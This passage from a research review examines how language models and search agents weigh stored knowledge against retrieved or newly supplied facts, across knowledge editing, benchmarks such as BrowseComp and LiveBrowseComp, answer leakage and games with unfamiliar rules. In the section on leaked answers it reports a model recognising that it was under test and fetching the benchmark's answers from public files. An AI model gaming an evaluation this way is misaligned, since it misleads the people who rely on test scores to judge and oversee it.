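Another example from Wu and colleagues shows a memory error at a later step. The supplied facts included the false claim that NASA made the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question asked where the manufacturer was headquartered. An earlier version of the system accepted NASA as the manufacturer but answered "Houston" instead of "Washington, D.C." Wu and colleagues describe this as stored knowledge overriding new information. However, the supplied facts did not include the location of NASA's headquarters, so the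 model had to rely on memory and recalled the wrong city.

Scoring each step can reveal errors in a model's reasoning. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) checks the number and accuracy of a model's written steps against a reference solution. It has a separate category for correct answers that skip some steps but get the rest right. This method can miss a stored fact that the model uses without mentioning, because it scores only what the model writes.

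Automatic checks also miss errors. *StepGap* (2026) describes a program that compares each step with the retrieved evidence. The paper also examines 13 errors that the program missed. In some, the program accepted a step containing a wrong fact from the model's memory because a retrieved passage shared words with the step. The most common cause, in six of the 13, was a difference in the level of detail, such as a passage that gave only a year when the question asked for a full date of birth.

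### Shortcuts after knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a trained model's weights without retraining the whole model. It can test for shortcuts, because changing an intermediate fact should often change the final answer. Researchers commonly use MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions with edits to one or more of the facts.

Ju and colleagues illustrate the test with a question about which continent will host the next Olympic Games. If an edit changes the host country from Japan to France, the answer should change from Asia to Europe. A model that associates the Games directly with Asia will give the old answer even if it correctly names France as the host.

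Ju and colleagues applied three editing methods to GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B, two older open models, and asked each multi-step question in three ways. In 15% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and method, the model answered all the component questions correctly but gave the old final answer to at least one version. They attribute about 20% of failures to shortcuts, where the model links the first entity directly to the last without working through the steps between. The first and last entities in these cases tended to occur together more often in Wikipedia, which supports their explanation.

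But a model can also give the old answer because it continues from the old intermediate fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives an example in which a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The model names Japan when asked about her citizenship, but may still name her old country's head of state when asked who leads her country.

Shi tested three newer models on 213 questions in which the edited fact was an intermediate step. After ordinary training on the new fact, the models answered about 30% correctly, compared with 51–54% for the same chains with the original facts. In a fill-in-the-blank version, Shi replaced the model's internal representation of the intermediate entity with one for the new entity. This raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%. A direct association between the person and the old head of state would not explain that improvement. Counting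 old answers, as Ju and colleagues did, may therefore overstate the number of shortcuts, although the models and editing methods differed.

Shi designed a training method to correct this representation, and it raised accuracy on the 213 questions to between 62% and 71%. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) instead proposes storing the new fact at several stages of the network's processing, because a fact needed for the first step has to be available earlier than one needed for the last.

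Overall scores on MQuAKE can hide these failures. Yang and Fan (2025) report in *ACE* that editing methods have particular difficulty when the edit involves an intermediate entity. But many of the questions don't test this, because a model can answer them by repeating the new fact. Wu and colleagues found that in 1,852 of 3,000 cases, one of the supplied new facts contained the final answer. In Shi's test of Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of 300 two-step questions ended in the edited fact. After ordinary training, the three models answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly.

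The failure rates from model editing don't apply directly to RAG, which supplies the new fact as text instead of changing the weights. A RAG system could still fail in the same way if a retrieved page updates an intermediate fact and the model answers from an older association without working through the steps.

### Correct reasoning without written steps

A model that answers immediately may have combined the facts internally rather than used a shortcut. To test this, researchers need questions whose first and last facts are unlikely to appear together in training text. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, which few texts would link to him.

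Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. The models had probably stored the facts these questions used, so the results do not show how well the models would combine new facts.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts to test how they use new ones. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

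Even when a model combines facts internally, it may not work through them in order. Liu and colleagues examined the internal states of GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions the models answered correctly. On four-step questions, they could often detect Llama's final answer earlier in processing than the first intermediate entity, but they did not find this reversal on two-step questions. The four-step result suggests that models may recall likely answers before establishing the facts that lead to them.

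### When a shortcut is useful

Skipping retrieval for some steps can be efficient if the answer is correct and the user can check it. *Demystifying deep search* (2025), which evaluates search agents, gives credit for combining partial search results with stored knowledge and calls this "legitimate reasoning". If a model remembers that a singer's debut album won the Mercury Prize, one search for the album may confirm it. Retrieving a separate document for every step would take longer and might not improve the answer.

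The check must cover the intermediate facts as well as the final one. A university's website may confirm that Marta Quist studied there, but it will not show that she has left Dunmore Tools. A system with time for only one search should look up who runs the company now, because that is more likely to have changed than where Quist studied.

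## Tests of search agents on old and recent facts

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests whether search agents find answers on the web or search only to confirm answers they already remember. It first examines how agents handle older questions, then introduces a new set of questions about facts from the preceding 90 days, which the models were unlikely to have stored.

Most of the older questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions published in 2025. Question writers start with an answer and describe it through obscure clues, so that it is hard to find but easy to check. In one question, the answer is the name of a school, and the clues include a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003.

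### Answers without any search

The researchers gave each model four attempts at every question without tools and counted a question as solved if at least one attempt was right (pass@4). On BrowseComp, these closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. Tools raised DeepSeek's score by 49.4 points to about 70% and MiniMax's by 28.5 points to about 73%. The final scores were close, although MiniMax had solved more than twice as many questions as DeepSeek without tools.

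Pass@4 gives full credit for one correct answer in four attempts, so a user who asks once would see a lower rate of correct answers. MiniMax is the smallest open model in the study, yet its closed-book score was far above those of the larger open models. Broad world knowledge alone is therefore unlikely to explain its score. MiniMax's training data may have included BrowseComp questions or answers.

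Other models have stored much less of this material. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested small open search agents, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. The models' closed-book scores were almost always close to zero. The models in *LiveBrowseComp* were mostly much larger, and their prompt urged them to guess. How much of BrowseComp a model can answer from memory therefore depends heavily on the model and the instructions.

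### Where agents get their search terms

In a second test, *LiveBrowseComp* traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared. A search for "Marta Quist" would count as originating from the model if no retrieved page had mentioned her yet, and from retrieval otherwise. For every model tested, more than half of the queries originated from the model, and the share exceeded 60% in the later rounds of a search.

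This is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it may seem, because an agent's query can contain a guess or a conclusion drawn from several pages rather than a recalled fact. BrowseComp questions also leave out the names a searcher would normally start from, so it is reasonable for an agent to propose candidates and check them.

The researchers also measured how often agents used a supporting document after retrieving it, counting it as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer during the next three rounds. The rate was 24.7% for GLM-5.1, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. Some of the remaining evidence may have influenced a search without being mentioned, or become useful later. Even so, the low rates mean that finding the right page was often not enough for an agent to use its evidence.

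*LiveBrowseComp* uses the term "intrinsic knowledge dependence" for this pattern, in which agents propose answers from stored knowledge and search mainly to confirm them. But the query counts come from older questions, for which the models often had relevant stored knowledge, so they don't show that agents search the same way when the facts are new.

### When the supporting documents are missing

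For a third test, the researchers took the BrowseComp-Plus collection and removed every document that supported the right answer. Agents could still search, but could find only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The table gives the pass@4 scores.

| Model | No tools | Search without supporting documents | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 36.5 |
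| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 23.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 15.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 13.9 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 13.9 |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 | 19.9 |

The agents lost about three quarters of their correct answers. If they had simply fallen back on stored knowledge whenever a search failed, they would have scored about as well as they did without tools. The loss therefore counts against simple fallback, even though the paper presents it as a sign of dependence on stored knowledge. Agents could still depend on stored knowledge if they take a candidate answer from memory, search for support and drop the candidate when they find none.

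An agent can be right to drop a plausible answer when a search is uninformative. *LiveBrowseComp*, though, argues that a robust agent should keep it. Keeping it would have raised the score in this test, because the experimenters had hidden the evidence for true answers. On the open web, however, an agent that finds no page naming Quist as head of Dunmore Tools has some reason to doubt that she still runs the company.

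The hard negatives may also have led agents to wrong answers. Testing agents on a collection of only irrelevant documents would show how much of the loss the hard negatives caused, but the researchers kept both types of document in the same index. Cheng and colleagues found that irrelevant text can itself suppress stored facts.

The prompts also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to "make your best educated guess" when uncertain and to commit to an answer. The default search prompt asked for cross-checked evidence from several sources and told models to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed the search prompt would withhold an answer it could remember but not confirm. To isolate the effect of the documents, the experimenters would have to use the same rule about guessing in both conditions.

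Long searches could also have lowered the scores. The general setup stopped an agent after 250 steps or 256,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and then required an answer based on the information it had gathered. That instruction doesn't encourage the agent to use what it already knew before searching. *LiveBrowseComp* reports only the correct answers in this test, so the failures could be wrong answers, abstentions or searches that reached the limit.

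Rousseau and colleagues separated these outcomes in a similar experiment. They replaced the search tool with a program that wrote a document for each query and controlled whether the document was relevant and true. When every document was irrelevant, the GPT-5 models mostly failed without giving a wrong answer. At low reasoning effort they tended to abstain, and at high effort they tended to keep searching until they used all 100 permitted tool calls. Search-R1, a small open agent, gave wrong answers 79.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% when the documents were good.

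In some cases, agents in the experiment also clearly answered from memory. When every relevant document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, scores fell almost to zero, as expected if the models had almost no stored answers to those questions. HotpotQA asks about facts in Wikipedia, which may be stored firmly enough that models keep their answers despite contrary documents. Answers pieced together from obscure BrowseComp clues are probably more tentative, which may be why the larger models abandoned theirs.

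Tools can lower a model's score even in an ordinary test. *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on multiple-choice questions about the scientific literature, with and without seven tools, and three models scored worse with the tools. Their stored knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the loss must have come from how they used the tools or what the tools returned.

### Questions about the last 90 days

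*LiveBrowseComp* uses questions about recent events so that models will not have stored the answers. The events come from six regularly updated databases covering news, films, video games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. The questions exclude widely reported events, because developers may add those to a model soon after they happen, and events whose details might still change.

Human annotators then turned the remaining events into 335 questions. One worked example is based on *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026. Without naming the film, the question describes one of its two production companies through a 1970s budgeting method, gives the number of letters in the other's name, and states that the director also played the lead. Reviewers checked the chain of evidence and looked for other valid answers. They also rejected any question that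 someone could solve within 30 minutes or from pages older than 90 days.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The next table compares their scores with tools on BrowseComp and on the new questions. These scores are averages over four attempts, so they are not directly comparable with the pass@4 scores above. The drops are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | BrowseComp | Recent questions | Drop in points |
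|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

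The abstract of *LiveBrowseComp* gives the range of these drops as 25 to 40 points, but in the table they run from 13.8 to 35.8 and average 28.6.

A drop this large could mean that the new questions are harder. To check, the researchers had people attempt both sets using only web search, and required them to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, in similar times. This is good evidence that the sets are about equally hard for people. It is weaker evidence about the 70% that people did not solve, and the models' BrowseComp scores show that the models solved many questions of that kind. Recent and obscure pages may also be harder to find through the single search service the agents used.

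Eight of the eleven models scored above 31% on the new questions. They lost most of their advantage over human searchers when stored knowledge no longer helped, but they still found new information about as often as people did.

Stored knowledge probably accounts for much of the drop. Agents finished a noticeable number of BrowseComp questions within very few turns, which would fit with their already suspecting the answer. They finished few of the new questions that quickly. Knowing even some of the facts also helps a model decide where to look, as it did for the agents in *SynthWorlds* when they recognized the names of links.

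The size of each model's drop fits this explanation less well. MiniMax had almost twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.1 on BrowseComp-Plus, but its score dropped slightly less. If the drop reflected only the loss of stored answers, MiniMax's score should have dropped far more.

*LiveBrowseComp* also concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance on recent facts. It reports a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new questions, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. But much of the change in rankings comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on the new questions. For the other ten models, the scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.92.

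Most of these questions involve a new entity or event. They seldom test a changed fact, because the researchers avoided answers that were likely to change and the closed-book scores indicate that models have few stored answers of any kind to these questions. A low score therefore shows that an agent failed to find new information, not that it gave an outdated answer from memory.

Some questions mix old and new facts. One uses a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 to identify an older vulnerability in an email marketing tool, and asks for the year of the older one. The answer, 2020, could well be in a model's weights, but the model needs the recent clue to identify the older vulnerability.

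### Automatically written questions about 2026

A second test, *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding with a different method. Language models searched the web and wrote 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. Each answer depends on information that appeared on or after 1 January 2026, although earlier steps may use older facts. Human evaluators solved 22% of a sample within two hours.

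Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 46.2% on the English questions and 38.3% on the Chinese ones. Without tools it scored 9.0% and 14.0%, while most other models scored below 5%. Some of the correct answers given without tools did not come from stored facts about 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out in 2025, answered 10.3% of the Chinese questions correctly without tools, so it must have guessed or inferred the answers from older facts. Some questions may also be faulty, since only 87.8% of a human-checked sample passed every check.

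*EvoBrowseComp* reports a drop from BrowseComp similar to that in *LiveBrowseComp*. For the three models it compares, English scores fell by 22.8 points for GLM-5, 27.0 for Qwen3.5-397B and 28.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. However, the BrowseComp scores came from developers' own reports, so the test conditions differed as well as the questions.

A limit of 40 tool calls also lowered some models' scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded it on 75.5% of the English questions at its maximum reasoning effort and scored 16.5%. At a lower effort setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored 16.5% under this limit, compared with 38.3% in *LiveBrowseComp*, where agents had up to 250 steps. An agent may therefore score low on recent facts because it ran out of tool calls, rather than because it could not answer without stored knowledge.

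Among four models from the Qwen3.5 family, the larger ones were better at finding new facts, although they had not stored more of them. With tools, English scores rose from 25.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model to 42.0% for the 397-billion-parameter one. Without tools, all four scored below 3%.

### Research tasks from before and after the training cutoff

Agents don't always do better on old material. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question from a published machine-learning paper and asked them to design experiments, run them and state a conclusion. One task was to determine how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in its input. The original paper found that accuracy was highest when the information was at the beginning or end. The agents did not receive that conclusion or the experimental design.

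The researchers compared papers published before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the approximate date its training data end, and sorted the tasks by difficulty. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of an agent's claims that were correct with the share of the paper's findings it recovered. The number of tasks is in brackets.

| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after cutoff | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after cutoff |
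|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

Both models did better on hard tasks from after the cutoff, and the other rows show no consistent pattern. Six of GPT-5's seven easy tasks come from older papers, so without the division by difficulty, it would appear to do much better on older papers, at about 44 points against 30 for newer ones.

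*FIRE-Bench* claims only that it found no strong signal of memorization, not that there was none. Some groups contain only one or two tasks, and a paper published before the cutoff may still have been missing from the training data. Another possible reason for the contrast with BrowseComp is that an agent that remembers a paper's conclusion still has to write code, run it and interpret the results, whereas an agent that remembers the answer to a BrowseComp question has almost finished. The results come from only two models, run mostly in August 2025, so they may not hold for newer ones.

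### Answers leaked onto the web

An agent can also do well on an old benchmark by finding the answer key online. Researchers often publish their test questions and answers, and other websites copy them. An agent that opens such a page reads the answer there rather than recalling it, so a closed-book test can't detect the problem.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this contamination on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished pages that only reveal that a benchmark exists, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. In one case, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch found the answer on the study-help site Chegg and immediately adopted it, abandoning its earlier reasoning.

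On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent came across an explicit answer to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its prediction was correct 19% of the time just before it saw the answer and 79% just after. The 19% figure exaggerates the effect because the researchers counted turns without a prediction as wrong.

The effect on overall scores was much smaller. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, on the medical questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the answers to 60 of 100 questions from a US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so leaked answers can have added little to its score. The effect could be larger on BrowseComp, where models have more to gain from leaked answers. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out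 during a test that it was being tested on BrowseComp and got the answers from public files.

Leaked answers raise scores on old questions but not on newly written ones. They may therefore explain part of the drop in scores reported in *LiveBrowseComp*, whose main comparison used live web search. They can't explain the results of the test with missing documents, because that test used a closed collection. If pages containing leaked answers enter training text, they can also raise a later model's closed-book score.

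### Results from later models

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, tested their own search agents in November 2026. To guard against leaks, they blocked the dataset site Hugging Face, rejected searches that named a benchmark, and filtered out pages that reproduced a question or its answer. Their 27-billion-parameter agent still scored 80.5% on BrowseComp when it could check its own work and try again if the check failed. An agent can therefore score highly without access to leaked answers during the test, though stored knowledge may still contribute.

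*LiveBrowseComp* also lists developers' scores of 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 61.4% in the paper's own test, which deliberately left out methods for summarizing or compressing a long search. This 22-point difference is almost as large as the model's drop from old to recent questions. Better search software might raise scores on recent facts too, so the range of 28% to 43% is a poor estimate of what current agents can do.

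The results on query origins, missing documents and the 90-day questions all come from models available by May 2026. *EvoBrowseComp* extends the comparison of scores with and without tools to Claude Opus 4.8, but it doesn't repeat the missing-document test. BrowseComp scores therefore don't show whether newer agents still discard correct answers when a search finds no support.

In FutureX, agents gather current information and predict future events in areas such as politics and finance, so no model could have stored the outcomes. In a weekly round in August 2026, the 27-billion-parameter agent from Chen and colleagues ranked first with 72.1 points, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 67.2. The round covered only 46 events, and the score reflects forecasting skill as well as search.

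## Tests in environments with unfamiliar rules

An unfamiliar rule contradicts one of a model's ordinary assumptions, unlike the renaming in *SynthWorlds*. For Dunmore Tools, where the presidency is ceremonial, a model still needs its general knowledge of what statutes are, where they usually describe a company's officers and how to read legal language. But its expectation that a president runs the company is misleading.

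A model may score low under altered rules because an expectation misled it, because the altered task is harder for anyone, or because the familiar version contains hints that the altered one lacks. To tell these apart, experimenters need a comparison that changes the expectation but not the difficulty, and few studies include one.

### Changed conditions and disguised puzzles

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) gave models familiar tasks under changed conditions. In base-nine addition, for example, 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89, although the method of carrying digits is the same. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study covered 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did much worse on the altered versions, but usually better than chance. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check that tested whether models had understood the changed condition,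 so misunderstanding explains little of its drop in performance. The check can't show whether GPT-4 reverted to the usual procedure or was just less practised at the new one.

No one seems to have rerun the full set on newer models, but researchers have kept testing planning puzzles with disguised vocabulary. In Blocksworld, a model must rearrange stacks of blocks one move at a time. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the descriptive words replaced by unrelated ones. In samples from *HyperTree Planning* (2025), a goal in the ordinary version is "Orange block on top of Blue block", and one in the disguised version is "Object d Craves Object b". The possible moves and their effects are the same, so a conventional planning program does equally well on both.

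In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every meaningful name in them with a random string. The table shows how many problems were solved.

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
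| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Because the problems are logically identical, the wording must have caused the losses. GPT-5 lost a quarter of its solutions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6%, although Gemini wrote much longer reasoning. Gemini often identified the disguised puzzle in its reasoning, for example recognizing a grid with boxes to push as the game Sokoban. This recognition does not explain how well it did, even though it could have let Gemini reuse stored strategies, because Gemini lost seven solutions in total across the four domains it recognized and the same number across the four it did not. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) similarly found that models could play a disguised version of tic-tac-toe competently without identifying it in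 their reasoning.

Disguising a puzzle can also make it harder. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the terms of Blocksworld, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never refused, but it wrote more malformed and impossible moves. *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of how agents discover tools, compared several kinds of meaningless label in otherwise identical worlds. Pronounceable nonsense such as "mifkand" led Claude Opus to imagine a fantasy game, including a "rune-sphere" that did not exist. The model had trouble handling random strings reliably, and single letters worked best. Some of the drop in performance on disguised puzzles may therefore come from the labels the experimenters chose.

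### Swapped symbols and altered laws

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models short programs with formal rules for running them, and asked for the result. In one version, familiar operators exchanged meanings, so 2 + 2 gave 0 and the usual association with "+" was false. In another, the operators were replaced with characters from a rarely seen ancient script, which removed helpful associations, and the supplied rules defined each character.

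Comparing swapped operators with new characters is one of the cleaner ways to separate the effect of a wrong expectation from that of unfamiliar notation. A model should do worse with swapped operators if it relies on their old meanings, and worse with new characters if it only needs familiar notation. The comparison is slightly uneven because the new characters take up more of the model's input. Across 11 models, accuracy reached 90% under the standard rules and fell by as much as 40 to 60 points under altered rules and with more complex programs. Because this drop combines the effects of altered rules and greater complexity, it does not measure how much the old meanings misled the models.

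In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) paired each scientific law with an altered version that has, for example, a different exponent or an extra interaction between quantities, and built a simulated system for each. In one task, the model is given both formulas and must work out which one governs the system. In the other, it must find the formula itself. The table shows how often seven of the nine models gave exactly the right formula for 20 well-known laws after four measurements.

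| Model | Both formulas shown, real law | Both formulas shown, altered law | No formulas shown, real law | No formulas shown, altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 96.7% | 65.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 63.3% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 88.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.3% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7% | 48.3% | 53.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 0% |
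| Qwen3.7 Plus | 81.7% | 38.3% | 48.3% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues interpret the zeros as a sign that familiar laws keep models from accepting altered ones. When both formulas were shown, however, the strongest models accepted the altered law about as readily as the real one, which is evidence against this interpretation for those models. The weaker models may well have favoured the familiar law, or they may have made mistakes writing out a more complicated one.

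A simpler explanation for the zeros is that four measurements are enough to confirm a formula the model already remembers, but rarely enough to determine an unknown one. Stored knowledge helped with the real laws and was of little use for the altered ones, so the zeros don't show that it did harm.

A second set of laws, taken from papers published after the models' training ended, supports this reading. The models had stored neither the published nor the altered versions of these laws, yet the altered ones were still harder. GPT-6 Astra found 20.8% of the published formulas and 9.7% of the altered ones. Part of the gap in the first set therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the altered formulas, although Zhao and colleagues altered the two sets by different methods. Finding the formula was also a strict standard. When three models received eight measurements and only had to make accurate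 predictions, they succeeded on 47% to 65% of the altered recent laws.

The error analysis has no category for falling back on the familiar law, so it doesn't show how often models did this. About half the failures of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol involved a wrong relation of some kind. GPT-6 Astra's most common error was failing to recover the exact formula. Zhao and colleagues note that strong models tended to fit a general-purpose curve instead of reasoning from physics.

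### Learning new rules from a text

In CL-bench, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supplied the new rules in writing. Experts wrote 500 texts containing invented, altered or very specialized knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the text, the model they tested this way solved under 1% of the tasks. With the text, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

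One text is a manual for the software that controls a fleet of delivery drones. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and demands a command, "force_launch_override()", that the manual does not contain. The model should reject that command and write a safe alternative using only documented ones. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected it, but its alternative left out the required request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four requirements, so it failed the task.

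The task requires general knowledge of how programs and manuals work, which Gemini had. Gemini overlooked an instruction it had been given. This is not an obvious case of fallback, since it did not replace the manual's rules with rules from elsewhere.

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping categories. Depending on the model, models ignored something in the text in 55% to 66% of their failed answers, misapplied it in 60% to 66%, and broke a formatting instruction in 33% to 46%. A model that ignores something in the text may be relying on stored knowledge, or its answer may just be incomplete. The texts include both knowledge that contradicts what models have stored and knowledge that is merely new. The main results don't separate the two, so CL-bench can't show how much false expectations hurt performance. The tasks are also hard for other reasons, including the length of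 the input and the need to infer laws. Every model solved fewer tasks as the input grew, and models solved only about 12% of tasks that required finding patterns in data or reasoning within a simulation.

The scores are also low partly because a model must meet every requirement of a task to solve it, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. A model that met each requirement independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

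Few later scores are available. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page listed only MiniMax M3, at 20.5%. Leading models have since improved greatly on other tests of unfamiliar rules, so the earlier 23.7% score is probably a poor guide to what they can do now.

### Changed software libraries

Programmers use libraries, collections of ready-made functions that their maintainers rename, remove and change. A model trained on an old version has learned specific details that are now wrong, but nearly everything else it learned about programming still applies.

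In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 real changes to Python libraries: 45 removals or planned removals, 128 modifications and 97 additions. For example, SciPy removed its "histogram" function and directed users to the one in NumPy. Eleven models received a description of each change and had to write a working example. They tried to use the new function 74.6% of the time, and the code ran in 42.6% of those attempts. Adding the full documentation raised the share of attempts that ran to 66.4%. Asking models to reason first or to check their own code raised it by about 11 points.

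When models did not adopt the change, they most often left the function out (42.1% of these errors). They used the old function in another 16.4% of these errors, which is the clearest sign of outdated knowledge. When models adopted the change but their code didn't run, wrong parameters were a common cause.

Ashik and colleagues compared different amounts of documentation but did not include unchanged functions of similar difficulty, so it's unclear how many of these programs failed because of outdated knowledge. The models were also older or small, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so the rates probably overstate the problem for current coding agents.

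### Games with hidden rules

In a game without instructions, an agent has to find the rules by acting. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games, some with rules that contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion, but working hard does not. Each agent plays a game five or ten times and can keep records between attempts.

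Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 11 models. Its peak scores averaged 80.1 on a normalized scale, compared with 34.0 for GPT-5 Mini. The best human player reached 84.3, but Li and colleagues chose that player by peak score. Over all attempts, Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and the player averaged 53.5.

To check that agents learned from experience, Li and colleagues also ran them without any memory of earlier attempts. Without memory, Kimi K3 improved by only 0.3 points between its early and late attempts, compared with 16.9 when it kept a full record. This shows that the improvement came from experience in earlier attempts. Measuring how much the strange rules hurt performance would require matching games in which hard work does earn promotion.

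Some errors in these games did not come from stored expectations. In a game about a haunted inn, an agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests but did not plan ahead, which left a later guest with nowhere to stay. In a game about making gems, after one combination of ingredients failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. That false belief came from the agent's own notes, so a model can stop testing an assumption even when the assumption did not come from training.

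ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 handmade visual games with almost no words, in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, describes the aim as testing whether systems can adapt to "unknown unknowns". ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and examines 160 recorded games to find out why they were so low.

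The models repeatedly mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. In another game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept that belief on the second level, where the real rule mattered, and never recovered. The most common failure, however, was that models saw what an action did but could not work out the general rule behind it. The analysis has no control condition, so it does not show how many games the models lost because of false analogies.

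Newer models have largely solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved the model's earlier reasoning. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The model had the same stored knowledge in both cases, so misleading expectations can't explain the gap. Much of the remaining failure seems to have come from the model losing track of what it had already worked out.

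By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page showed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller models still scored poorly, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

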